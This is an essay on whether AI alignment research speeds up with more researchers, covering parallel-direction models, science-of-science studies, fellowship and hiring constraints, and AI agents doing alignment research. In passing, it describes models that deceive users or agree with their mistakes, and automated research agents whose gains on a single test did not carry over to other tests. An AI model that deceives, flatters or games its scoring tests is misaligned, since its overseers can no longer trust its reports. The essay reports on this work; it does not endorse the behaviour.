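A fellowship could choose its fellows perfectly and still not bring a solution any closer if the work takes a fixed number of years, however many able people join it. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that alignment is largely like this because its researchers don't "stack". He says researchers stack if quadrupling a highly skilled team lets it finish in about a quarter of the time.

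Soares based this on what he had seen of the field's leading researchers. Whenever someone arrived with the skill and drive to open a promising direction, that direction was a new one. He saw no synergy between Yudkowsky's research and Christiano's, thought Wentworth's arrival had not really sped up either, and thought Kosoy's work went in yet another direction. He had also tried several ways to get multiple lead researchers to work in the same direction, and had failed.

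He didn't blame anyone for this. He thought there were a great many possible approaches, that few people had an intuition that guided them towards a plausible one, and that each new person's intuition would probably lead somewhere different. He thought physics and mathematics had often grown this way, and he hoped that at least one direction was right. But he worried that adding people would hardly make the work go faster.

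### What helpers can speed up

Soares guessed that like-minded partners and good administrative support could make a research lead about twice as fast. This factor has a simple interpretation. Suppose a share s of a project has to be the lead's own thinking, and k people divide the rest equally. The project then goes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If the lead must do half the work alone, four people sharing the other half make the project 1.6 times as fast, and adding more helpers can't make it more than twice as fast. If the lead must do only a tenth alone, four people make it 3.1 times as fast, and the limit is ten times. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use for machines with several processors. It overestimates the speedup for people, because explaining the work to helpers also takes time.

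### What more directions can speed up

New leads can also try different directions at the same time. The table shows the average wait, in years, until the first direction succeeds. In every column, a single direction takes 30 years on average.

| Number of directions | Exactly 30 years each | Random, averaging 30 years | 10 fixed years plus a random part averaging 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
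| 5 | 30 | 6 | 14 |
| 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 11 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 10.2 |

The column of 30s is Soares's example, which he called crude. He accepted that real directions differ in length and that adding people therefore saves some time, though not necessarily much.

One reader proposed treating the time each direction takes as random instead. If success is equally likely in every year, however long ago the work began, the chance that one direction is still unfinished after t years is exp(−t/30). The chance that n independent directions are all unfinished is exp(−nt/30), so the average wait for the first success is 30/n years. Separate directions then save as much time as perfect teamwork would. But the assumption is generous, because it implies that a researcher who had spent 20 years on a direction would be no nearer to success than on her first day, and that a hundred newcomers with a hundred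 different ideas could expect a solution in under four months.

Most research probably needs some years of learning, building tools and finding out which questions make sense before anyone can succeed. If that takes ten years, and success in a single direction then takes a random time that averages 20 more, the average wait for the first success among n directions is 10 + 20/n years. Going from one direction to five shortens the wait by 16 years, but going from 20 to 100 shortens it by less than one.

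The fixed years matter even more when there is a deadline. If 15 years remain, a single direction of this kind has a 22% chance of succeeding in time, and five directions have a 71% chance of producing at least one success. If eight years remain, the chance is zero for any number of directions. Adding helpers who double a lead's speed then does more good than adding new leads, because the helpers shorten the fixed years too. Five directions with such helpers would have a 78% chance of at least one success within eight years.

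All of this assumes that every direction eventually works. Another reader thought it more realistic that most directions lead nowhere and that nobody can tell which ones until someone tries them. Suppose each has a 5% chance of working. Ten directions then give a 40% chance that at least one works, and 50 give a 92% chance. More people would make success more likely, even if it doesn't come sooner. But these figures hold only if the directions fail independently. If the 50 directions are really ten ideas with five variations each, and the variations of an idea work or fail together, the chance falls back to 40%.

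Someone else had simulated a field in which results are heavy-tailed and only the best one counts, and found that the best result improved almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Growth that fast requires a very heavy tail. If the share of attempts with a value above x falls as 1/x^α, the best of n attempts grows roughly as n^(1/α). This is nearly proportional to n when α is close to 1, but when α is 2, quadrupling the attempts only doubles the best result. Soares's concern would still apply with the heavier tail, since each attempt may need a minimum number of years.

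### Learning from failed directions

Earlier researchers' failures can shorten the fixed years for those who come next. The first people to worry about AI had to find out for themselves whether there was an easy way around the problem, or whether anyone could read a model's internal workings. Someone who joins later can read what happened to those who tried. Soares made the related point that the first generation may be unable to see the directions that work, because people first need to grow up with its partial successes and failures. The second generation has to wait for the first to fail, so this benefit takes time to arrive.

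Some readers thought that alignment researchers could build on one another's work better if they wanted to. One complained that people in the field would rather invent their own formalism than use existing theories, such as the neuroscientist Karl Friston's, because inventing is more fun and earns more approval on LessWrong. Academic reviewers usually force authors to build on earlier work. Another reader had talked to newcomers and found that most had their own research ideas but believed nobody would pay them unless they fitted into someone else's. Both descriptions could be accurate, the first of established theorists and the second of people looking for a grant. That would explain why Soares saw every able newcomer open a new direction while a critic of the field's growth saw many new groups and almost no new agendas.

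Soares's failed attempts to unite several leads are also weak evidence that nobody can do it. As one reader pointed out, getting able people to work together is a skill of its own, and even professional managers often fail at it.

Others rejected the comparison with physics and mathematics. One reader argued that machine learning has not needed decades of building up concepts, and that safety researchers should bet on making progress by experiment. The reader thought that if alignment required long theoretical work, we would probably be doomed anyway. This reasoning may be a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it is not evidence that alignment can be solved quickly.

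Famous projects don't settle the matter either, because people remember the successes better. When someone cited groups of brilliant people who had succeeded together, another reader countered with the X-33 and the National Aero-Space Plane, which took a lot of effort and never produced anything that could fly, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Studies of whole scientific fields avoid this problem, though they have others.

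### Whether science depends on its ordinary researchers

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to astonishingly mediocre people. *The Ortega Hypothesis* (Cole and Cole, 1972) tested this idea on physics by taking the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists and checking whose work it cited. According to Nintil, a blog about how science works, 60% of the citations went to physicists at nine leading departments, which had 21% of all physicists, and 70% went to the 26% who had won at least one award. Per head, each group received about six times as many citations as the physicists outside it. Papers of little influence also relied heavily on the work of elite physicists.

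Cole and Cole tentatively concluded that physics might advance just as fast with far fewer physicists. They accepted that important papers also cite some work by ordinary scientists, but thought that many other people could have done that work. Suppose there are 100 ordinary scientists, and three leaders each cite ten of them, with no overlap. The other 70 contribute nothing to the leaders' papers. A funder could save money by not funding those 70, but only if it knew beforehand who they would be.

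Citations are also an imperfect record of influence. Critics of Cole and Cole objected that authors leave out sources they take for granted. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, found the same errors repeated from paper to paper in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis, evidence that some authors had cited works without looking at them. Fame could also add to the elite's citations, although this effect may be small. Nintil describes a study which found that when biomedical researchers won a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, their earlier papers gained only about one extra citation each.

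Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, repeated the test on papers published in 2003 in 6,578 journals. In all four broad fields, the most cited papers relied more on earlier highly cited work than less cited papers did. To check whether researchers were simply citing papers that were already famous, they looked separately at references to papers from 2002, which had had little time to become famous, and found much the same pattern. The differences were large in the life and health sciences but much smaller in the physical sciences, which included mathematics and computer science. Even the top papers cited a notable amount of middling work, and Bornmann and colleagues conceded that nobody knows whether those papers could have been written without it.

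A change in hiring gives better evidence about the effect of adding people. American physics departments appointed many more assistant professors in the early 1960s and then sharply fewer. If the large cohorts had included people who were not good enough, a smaller share should have produced work that anyone used. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, measured the share of each cohort with at least one citation in the first three years and found it roughly constant. They concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute rises in proportion to the number who enter. Stephen Cole had suggested in an earlier study that physics could shrink without slowing down, and this conclusion withdrew that suggestion.

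Most new physicists still had little influence. Of those appointed between 1963 and 1965, 45% received no citations over 11 years. The extra posts produced more contributors and more people whose work nobody cited. A single citation is a low standard for counting someone as a contributor, and the supply of good candidates may have grown along with the posts. The result is still encouraging for a field that turns away most of its applicants. It doesn't show whether physics advanced faster, because the extra contributors could have been working on the same things as everyone else.

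### Duplicated work and harder problems

In a 2017 draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues defined research productivity as the growth rate of some technology, or of the whole economy, divided by the number of researchers. For the American economy, they measured growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain. Since the 1930s this growth had fallen by about half while research effort had risen 23-fold, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 48. The effort figure is rough because it comes from spending on "intellectual property products", which include music, books and films as well as research, divided by the pay of college graduates.

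Duplication could account for part of the decline. If two teams make the same discovery, the field has paid twice for one result. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and describe it with a parameter λ:

growth = α × S^λ

where S is the number of researchers and α is their productivity once the formula has allowed for duplication. If λ is 1, there is no duplication. If λ is 1/2, progress rises with the square root of headcount, as in the earlier selection model. With λ at 3/4, the 48-fold fall in productivity shrinks to 22-fold, and with λ at 1/2 it shrinks to 10-fold. Even if λ were zero, so that extra researchers added nothing at all, productivity would still have fallen by half. Duplication therefore can't explain the whole decline. Nintil also reports that Bloom and his co-authors tried a correction for duplicated research, which weakened their result but didn't remove it.

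Computer chips are harder to interpret. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades. Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The estimate in their draft was 75 times, so these figures depend a good deal on method. Growth would have been just as steady if each doubling had become 18 times as hard and the extra researchers had made up for it, or if the doublings were no harder and the extra researchers had achieved nothing. A field that stopped hiring would slow down only in the first case. Bloom and colleagues favour the first explanation, which seems much more plausible for an industry that pays for its own research, but the figures alone can't rule out the second.

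The decline also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the study, points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so a doubling now adds far more transistors than it did then. Measured in transistors per researcher, productivity has risen more than a millionfold.

Neither measure suits alignment, where people want to solve particular problems before a deadline, but duplication matters there too. If λ is 1/2, McAleese's figure of 21% annual growth in technical safety staff increases the rate of progress by only 10% a year. If researchers solve the easier problems first, some or all of that gain will only offset the greater difficulty of the problems that remain.

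### Small and large teams

Funders who want more researchers can add them to existing teams or pay for new ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, compared the results of small and large teams using more than 43 million articles, along with patents and software. They scored each paper with a disruption index:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

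Here F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. A score of +1 means that later papers cite the paper but never its references, and −1 means that they always cite both.

Disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew. Papers by single authors were as likely as those by teams of five to be among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person and allowed for subject, so differences between the people who prefer small and large teams explain only part of it. They also found that large teams often developed ideas that had come from small ones. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) likens this to large companies buying start-ups.

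Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026) that the finding is largely an artefact. Larger teams cite more references, and the longer a paper's reference list, the more likely a later paper is to cite something on it, which moves the later paper from F to B. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size. They also proposed a new index, which calculates D separately for each reference and averages the results. On this index, average disruption rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index was also much better than the old one at telling prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones.

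Lin, Yang and Wu replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), objecting that averaging over references gives obscure sources as much weight as famous ones. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, 80 of them also cite the famous study it extends, and another 20 papers cite only the famous study. The old index gives −0.5, correctly showing that the paper builds on the famous study. If the paper also has nine references that no later paper cites, each of those scores +1, and the new index gives +0.85. Among 511 Nobel Prize papers, Lin and colleagues found 107 with negative scores on the old index, and 106 of these had positive scores on the new one.

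Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists, which is a more direct test than deleting references. Teams, especially those of ten or more, were still more likely than single authors to be in the lowest 5% for disruption. This supports the claim that large teams do more work that strengthens existing ideas. It doesn't show that small teams do more work that overturns them, because the comparison covered only the lowest end of the scale. Neither side has shown what would happen if a particular team added a member.

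The finding is weaker still for AI safety. The original pattern had consistent exceptions in computing and engineering, where researchers, like those in AI safety, publish mainly at conferences that the database left out. Wu and colleagues also found that small teams with grants from large government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. They suggested this might be because reviewers are cautious or because teams commit to the plan that was funded. If so, a funder who pays for many small AI safety teams but asks each for a low-risk proposal may get little variety.

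Established leaders can also affect how much newcomers contribute. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues found that after an eminent life scientist died early, the scientist's collaborators published less in that research area and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. A leading scientist may therefore help close colleagues but discourage everyone else. AI safety has a few well-known leaders and funders, so it may need to make room for outsiders' ideas before adding outsiders helps much.

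### Which safety work divides up

Attacks on models are close to the case of random times. Many people can try to break the same safeguard in different ways, and one success is enough to show that it's weak. Tests for dangerous capabilities also divide up well, because one team can test for help with biological weapons while another tests for hacking. Checking published results does too, since teams repeating different experiments don't have to wait for each other. All of this work involves some duplication, and finding a weakness is often easier than repairing it.

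Theory is closer to Soares's case while researchers are still working out what the problem is. One person may need years to find a useful way to state it, and ten assistants can't do that thinking for them. Once someone has stated a problem precisely, many people can attempt it independently. Levine's survey offers mathematicians open problems of this kind, which lets more people share the work.

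The field has also changed since Soares wrote. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* described many alignment researchers in 2023 as doing "blue-sky theory", with little connection to real models. Most of the conference papers in Silva and Oduro's count are about interpretability, attacks on models or alignment training, work that more people can share. Soares could accept this and still say, as Wentworth does, that the most important problems are outside these areas.

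Interpretability probably combines fixed and random times. Researchers need years to develop reliable methods, but can then apply them to many models and behaviours at once. Wentworth suggested that interpretability needs about ten times as long as the field seems to have. If he is right and the work divides perfectly, ten times as many researchers could make up the difference. With λ at 1/2, it would take a hundred times as many, and if most of the time is fixed, no number of researchers would be enough.

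## What growth costs the researchers already there

People who fear losing rapid progress think growth takes time and attention from the researchers doing the best work, and that some of the people it brings in will end up making AI systems more powerful. They consider these effects worse than newcomers repeating one another's work, which would waste funders' money but not harm anyone else's research.

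### Who supervises the newcomers

One critic of rapid growth, who regularly interviewed leading researchers, wrote that many of the people with the best chance of making progress on alignment were busy dealing with newcomers. Researchers often complained to the critic that their environment had become a worse place to think as people with less background arrived, though not all did. The comment must predate the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, because it mentions FTX as a successful company. It is an old impression of private conversations, but later interviews with employers support it.

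In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and other leading figures for MATS, and published the results in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They asked which employers needed connectors such as Christiano, who link theory to experiment; iterators, who run experiments; and amplifiers, who manage people and projects. Most employers wanted iterators, though organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers even more. Small organisations had little use for another connector, because a connector had usually founded them to pursue their own idea. As a reader pointed out, asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

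The interviews began as a check on the common claim that AI safety is mainly short of research leads. Kidd (2023) had made that claim a year earlier in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, writing that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. MIRI hired five people as soon as a new lead joined, despite a long hiring freeze. yams and colleagues found that the claim applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and even there, skill at managing people often mattered more than original ideas.

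This makes the shortage easier to fix. One of the interviewers estimated that a manager makes room for 5–10 more iterators and is responsible for about half of the team's output, so hiring one manager can be worth 2.5–5 employees. That assumes the organisation can find the iterators and could not have hired them without the manager. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team agreed that management was the most important role the team was hiring for. Good managers are fairly common outside AI safety, while an iterator from outside may need six months or more of training. Google DeepMind has separated managing people from leading research, which lets it hire managers who have no research agenda.

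MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but organisations could not absorb them, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the mentoring gets worse. So employers looked for people who needed almost no supervision. They relied most on recommendations from trusted people who had worked with the candidate, since a bad hire would use up time they didn't have. A shortage of senior researchers' time can therefore make a field harder for outsiders to enter, even if everyone in it wants it to be open. Some larger organisations could have absorbed more people, but internal limits on staff numbers kept them from hiring.

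Both rounds report impressions from interviews, and MATS has a stake in the subject because it trains newcomers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of published writing on hiring in the field, warns that it relies heavily on a few sources, especially MATS and Kidd. Several articles that describe the same shortage may therefore be based on the same few dozen conversations.

### More graduates than staff, and still a shortage

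Beth Barnes, chief executive of METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do on their own, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers although it had raised plenty of money. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It has since secured commitments of about $71 million. That would pay 141 people the highest advertised salary for a year, about four times its staff, if METR spent nothing on anything else.

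金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, adds that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited which questions they could study, and he would be delighted if the field had ten times as many people. METR's president, Chris Painter, said it pays about as much as AI companies do but can't offer shares. For someone at a company whose value is rising fast, the shares may be worth more than the salary, so in that sense METR may be short of money after all.

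When METR hires an experienced safety researcher, another project may lose one. Someone at METR said the organisation tried not to pull people away from good work and had not much reduced the supply of technical safety researchers. A critic recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and thought they would probably otherwise be working on something related. METR may still be the best place for them, but if the critic is right, the field has grown less than METR's hiring suggests.

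Many people want to join the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000–2,500 people will complete technical fellowships in 2026, roughly three to four times McAleese's count of technical staff. The figure is uncertain because the author had been in the field for only four months and had not yet published the research behind it. It also double-counts people who complete more than one fellowship in a year. Even half that number would still exceed McAleese's count.

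The same author found that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, which runs one of them, puts its own rate at around 3% and the rate at similar programmes at 1–5%. Getting a place is easier than these figures suggest, because people apply to several programmes. If the same 1,000 people applied to ten programmes and each programme accepted a different 3%, 30% of them would get a place.

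Many fellowships also leave places unfilled, so they could take more people without finding more mentors. Either too few applicants are good enough, or the programmes can't tell which ones are. The second explanation is plausible because programmes with thousands of applications have little time to read each one.

Mentoring a fellow takes much less of senior researchers' time than supervising an employee. MATS has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each round. If each fellow needs two hours of a mentor's time a week for twelve weeks, the average mentor spends 29 hours per round. Mentoring 2,250 fellows would take 54,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. That is 5% of a year's work for 600 technical researchers, but it would be 30% for 100 research leads if they did all the mentoring. An employer who then hires a fellow may have to supervise them for years. The field can therefore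 train thousands of fellows and still be unable to employ most of them.

Growth also requires more grantmakers and senior operations staff, who are scarce. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, only about 30–60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and they leave promising projects unfunded because they don't have time to assess them. Senior operations staff handle things like recruitment and finance, and an organisation without them may have its researchers do that work.

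### When a newcomer repays the time

As an invented example, suppose a senior researcher produces 10 units of research a year and gives up 1 of them to supervise a newcomer. The newcomer produces 0.5 units in the first year and 2 a year after that. The table shows the field's total gain or loss, depending on how many years remain in which research can still make a difference.

| Years remaining | Supervision in the first year only | Supervision every year | Supervision every year, newcomer's work worth half as much |
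| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 2 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.75 |
| 5 | +7.5 | +3.5 | −0.75 |

Training the newcomer is a net loss for the field if one year is left and a net gain if two are left, unless the newcomer's work is worth much less than the senior researcher's. In the last column, a unit of the newcomer's work is worth half a senior unit. From the second year on, the newcomer's work only makes up for the senior work lost to supervision, so the field never recovers the first year's loss. Wentworth would value most newcomers' work at far less than half, and would therefore see a loss however many years remain.

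Rodriguez thinks the point of no return may be 12 to 18 months away, about where the first two columns turn from a loss to a gain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives a gloomier forecast. It discusses a METR investigation at Anthropic, which found AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before. He thinks a simple extrapolation could leave less than a year until AI systems improve themselves without human help, although he accepts that the estimates may be wrong.

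A senior researcher can decide whether to take on a newcomer without being sure how much time remains. Suppose she thinks it is either one year or five, and that she would have to supervise the newcomer every year. She would lose 0.5 units in the first case and gain 3.5 in the second, so she should take the newcomer unless she is more than 87.5% sure that only one year remains. But research might be more valuable if time is short, because fewer people will have the chance to do it. If she counts each unit five times as heavily in the one-year case, the threshold falls to 58%.

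MATS drew almost the opposite conclusion about time in 2023. It argued that growth matters more when time is short, because the field then has to pursue many directions at once, and that growth should be slower and more careful when there is more time. Both views can be right, because MATS was not thinking of newcomers who need a year to become useful. yams and colleagues write that it is more reliable to choose applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch. Someone who produces 1.5 units in the first year makes up for the supervision within that year.

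The example also shows the value of a manager. If the senior researcher supervised eight newcomers alone, she would give up 8 of her 10 units, and the field would lose 4 units in the first year. If a manager who does no research took over half of the supervision, she would give up only 4 units. The newcomers would produce 4, so the field would break even in the first year and gain 12 units in the second. The manager's salary is an extra cost, but a funder with money to spare and few senior researchers should be glad to pay it.

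Some training needs hardly any senior researchers. Kidd noted that machine learning engineering courses can run on a large scale because ordinary machine learning tutors can teach them. He thought future research leads needed close mentoring, though, because much of what a good mentor knows has never been written down. If a few newcomers eventually become leads themselves, the return is much higher than in the table, but that depends on having enough time.

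### Crowded fields

Even a senior researcher who refuses to supervise anyone may find it harder to keep up with a larger field. Someone who reads 100 papers a year could have read all 34 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found for 2020, but only 8% of those they found for 2025, and may have missed the best paper of that year.

Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied this problem in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*. They expected large fields to be bad at recognising new ideas, for two reasons. Readers with too many papers to read would fall back on well-known ones and judge new work by how it relates to them. And when many new ideas appeared at once, they would compete for attention, so none would gradually gain a following.

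To test this, Chu and Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects. They looked at how citation patterns changed with the number of papers a field published in a year. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%. In larger fields, the list of most cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely to ever join it.

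The pattern is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that adding researchers slows discovery. Fields usually get larger as they get older, which makes the effects of size hard to separate from those of age. The same papers may also stay famous because the field has found methods that work. The top 1% of a large field contains more papers than the top 1% of a small one, so attention is not necessarily going to fewer people. Chu and Evans also found that papers in large fields were less disruptive, but they used the kind of index that Huang and Xie have since criticised.

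AI safety is also far smaller than the fields where the effect was strongest. Silva and Oduro counted 1,282 papers for 2025, about an eighth of electrical engineering's output at the smaller of the two sizes. The comparison is less reassuring if safety researchers compete for attention with the rest of machine learning. At the big conferences, a paper with a new idea about alignment is one of thousands on all kinds of subjects.

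Crowding could also make people more cautious. The critic who reported researchers' complaints argued that large groups push their members to conform, because one person can damage a group's reputation more easily than improve it. The critic cited Covid-19, when more countries and researchers than in any earlier pandemic could have tried something different, but most governments copied each other. An advocate of growth replied that 10,000 safety researchers would work in hundreds of organisations, each with its own small circle of colleagues, much as start-ups do, rather than as one large group.

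The critic doubted that this would work without some outside measure of success. Start-ups can ignore what everyone else thinks because customers eventually show whether they were right. Alignment researchers have no such customers, and most newcomers need a mentor and a funder who approve of their plans. The Covid example is weak, since governments have reasons to copy each other that researchers don't, but the point about start-ups is good. According to yams and colleagues, funders of independent researchers said they would rather have more proposals on a few promising existing directions than many speculative new ones. With such funders, growth could easily make the popular directions more crowded without adding new ones.

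They may have good reasons, because existing directions still have plenty of work left. One interviewer thought each research agenda in the 2024 interviews could absorb more than 100 iterators with enough managers and money. If that is right, crowding hinders the spread of new ideas long before the field runs out of useful experiments.

People also disagree about whether growth has already lowered the quality of newcomers. A critic said that the typical MATS fellow had obviously become weaker over several rounds, and that half of them could no longer really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. A defender of the programme replied that its acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that programming test scores and mentors' ratings had risen. The lower acceptance rate did not impress the critic, because more competition gives applicants a stronger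 reason to learn how to pass the selection, whatever they think about AI risk.

The two sides were partly talking about different things, because a fellow can be better than earlier fellows at running experiments but worse at deciding which experiments matter. Both accepted that mentors increasingly want people who can run machine learning experiments, and the defender thought this was good. Neither side published figures for individual mentors over time, which would show whether the same mentors now rate their fellows higher or the programme has added mentors who want different skills.

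A fellow who runs experiments well but can't choose them needs a senior researcher to choose them. One mentor, who thought most of the projects at a recent MATS event were shallow, has begun selecting fellows who would be happy to think for three months with nothing to show for it. This may give the field more people who can set their own direction, but it is risky for the fellows, who have to compete for further funding when the programme ends.

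### From safety training to capabilities research

The skills fellows learn are also useful for making AI systems more powerful. Someone who can quickly run experiments on a language model could find its weaknesses or improve its performance, and AI companies pay very well for the second kind of work. Growing the field could therefore speed up the developments that safety researchers are trying to keep up with.

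MATS replied to this worry in 2023. Its typical fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% of fellows were undergraduates. Most fellows would probably have worked in AI anyway, so training them had not created new AI researchers. The programme advertised mainly among people who already cared about AI risk and asked applicants difficult questions about safety. It also paid considerably less than the typical fellow could earn as an intern at a company, so people who only wanted a career in AI had better options.

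MATS also argued that one more typical fellow working on safety does enough good to offset the harm from 5–10 more typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation that barely affect the risk. Even if the number is only five, the programme would do more good than harm as long as fewer than five out of six fellows moved to capabilities work because of it. MATS thought it very unlikely that the programme would produce even one to five capabilities researchers per round.

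But the exchange rate is only an opinion, and it probably uses the wrong comparison. People selected for their skill with language models are likely to work on something important in AI even if they leave safety, and many could get jobs at the companies building the most advanced systems. Someone who thinks that one researcher at those companies does five times as much harm as a safety researcher does good has reason to worry if more than one fellow in six moves to them.

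The best available figure on what fellows do later is fairly encouraging. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports MATS's own finding that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded safety organisations. A separate summary of several other programmes also suggests about 80%, but it relies on rough judgements and has no formal definition of safety work. Most of the remaining 20% of MATS's alumni probably do something other than capabilities research. Even if all of them had moved into it, and would not have done so otherwise, each would have to do more than four times as much harm as a safety researcher does good for the programme to be harmful overall.

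The results of a survey of MATS alumni from the third quarter of 2025 are hard to use. Its 123 respondents chose whether to answer, and people still working on safety were probably more willing to do so. A table covering 106 of them implies that about 95% work at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a leading AI company, so most must be counted in both groups. The written summary beside the table doesn't match it, giving 50–80% or more for safety organisations.

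The survey also doesn't show what people do at these companies. An alumnus at Anthropic might study how to detect deception by a model, make a new model better at programming, or do both. According to MATS's 2025 interviews, engineers who build safety measures into a company's products have to keep the model useful while making it safer, so even a job that is clearly safety work may help the company sell a more powerful system.

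Some people may also move from safety to capabilities work by starting companies. AI companies now pay well for reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks that models practise on during training. In the discussion of MATS's quality, one participant knew of only two start-ups in this business that had come out of AI safety. The other offered to bet that there would be many more within a year or two, because the business had only recently become so profitable. Two companies are weak evidence of a trend. But a count of alumni working in "AI" or "AI safety" would not distinguish founding one of these companies from founding an organisation that tests models for danger.

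MATS could answer much of this by asking alumni what they worked on in the past month instead of who employs them, and by following up with those who didn't answer the first survey. It could also ask the same question of applicants it nearly accepted. If those applicants went into capabilities research as often as alumni did, the fellowship would not be the reason alumni went into it.

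## How AI systems that do research change the value of people

The calculations so far assume that people do the research, but AI agents now do some of it. These systems write code, run it and act on the results for hours or days without help. They could make headcount less important, because one person can run many agents, or ability less important, because an average researcher can use them too. They could also make both average and very able researchers scarcer. The outcome depends largely on whether a computer can score the work.

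### Research with a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) says that human researchers were the bottleneck in alignment, because exciting directions far outnumbered the people to work on them. Its AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and did better than human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic on a wider range of problems. It covered ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small model for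 about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agent tried again.

On each test, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, raising the result from 60% to 90% closed three quarters of the gap. A method's overall score was zero if it failed to improve the result on any one test, and the program disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

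The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

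Chen and his co-authors don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people never learned how their ideas had scored and couldn't improve them, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. If all the ideas were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of four human ideas only 1.0. The unseen tests show that the agents' methods work, but the size of their lead over the human ideas is doubtful.

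The agents' clearest advantage was quantity, because for work like this a funder can buy attempts far more cheaply by running agents than by hiring people. The study paid people $150 an hour, so eight hours of a person's time cost $1,200. Five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960 at $4 an hour each, not counting the computers that trained the models. But somebody still had to choose the failures and find good tests for them, and when agents worked towards a single test, their gains did not carry over to other tests.

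### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and rented processors for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

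The agents did all the engineering, although the team had to fix one bug in the software that ran them. The agents repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the team's eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dropped them after experiments too small to settle anything. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Each agent could ask a second AI to review its drafts. The reviewer rejected every draft, often for reasons the authors later gave, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

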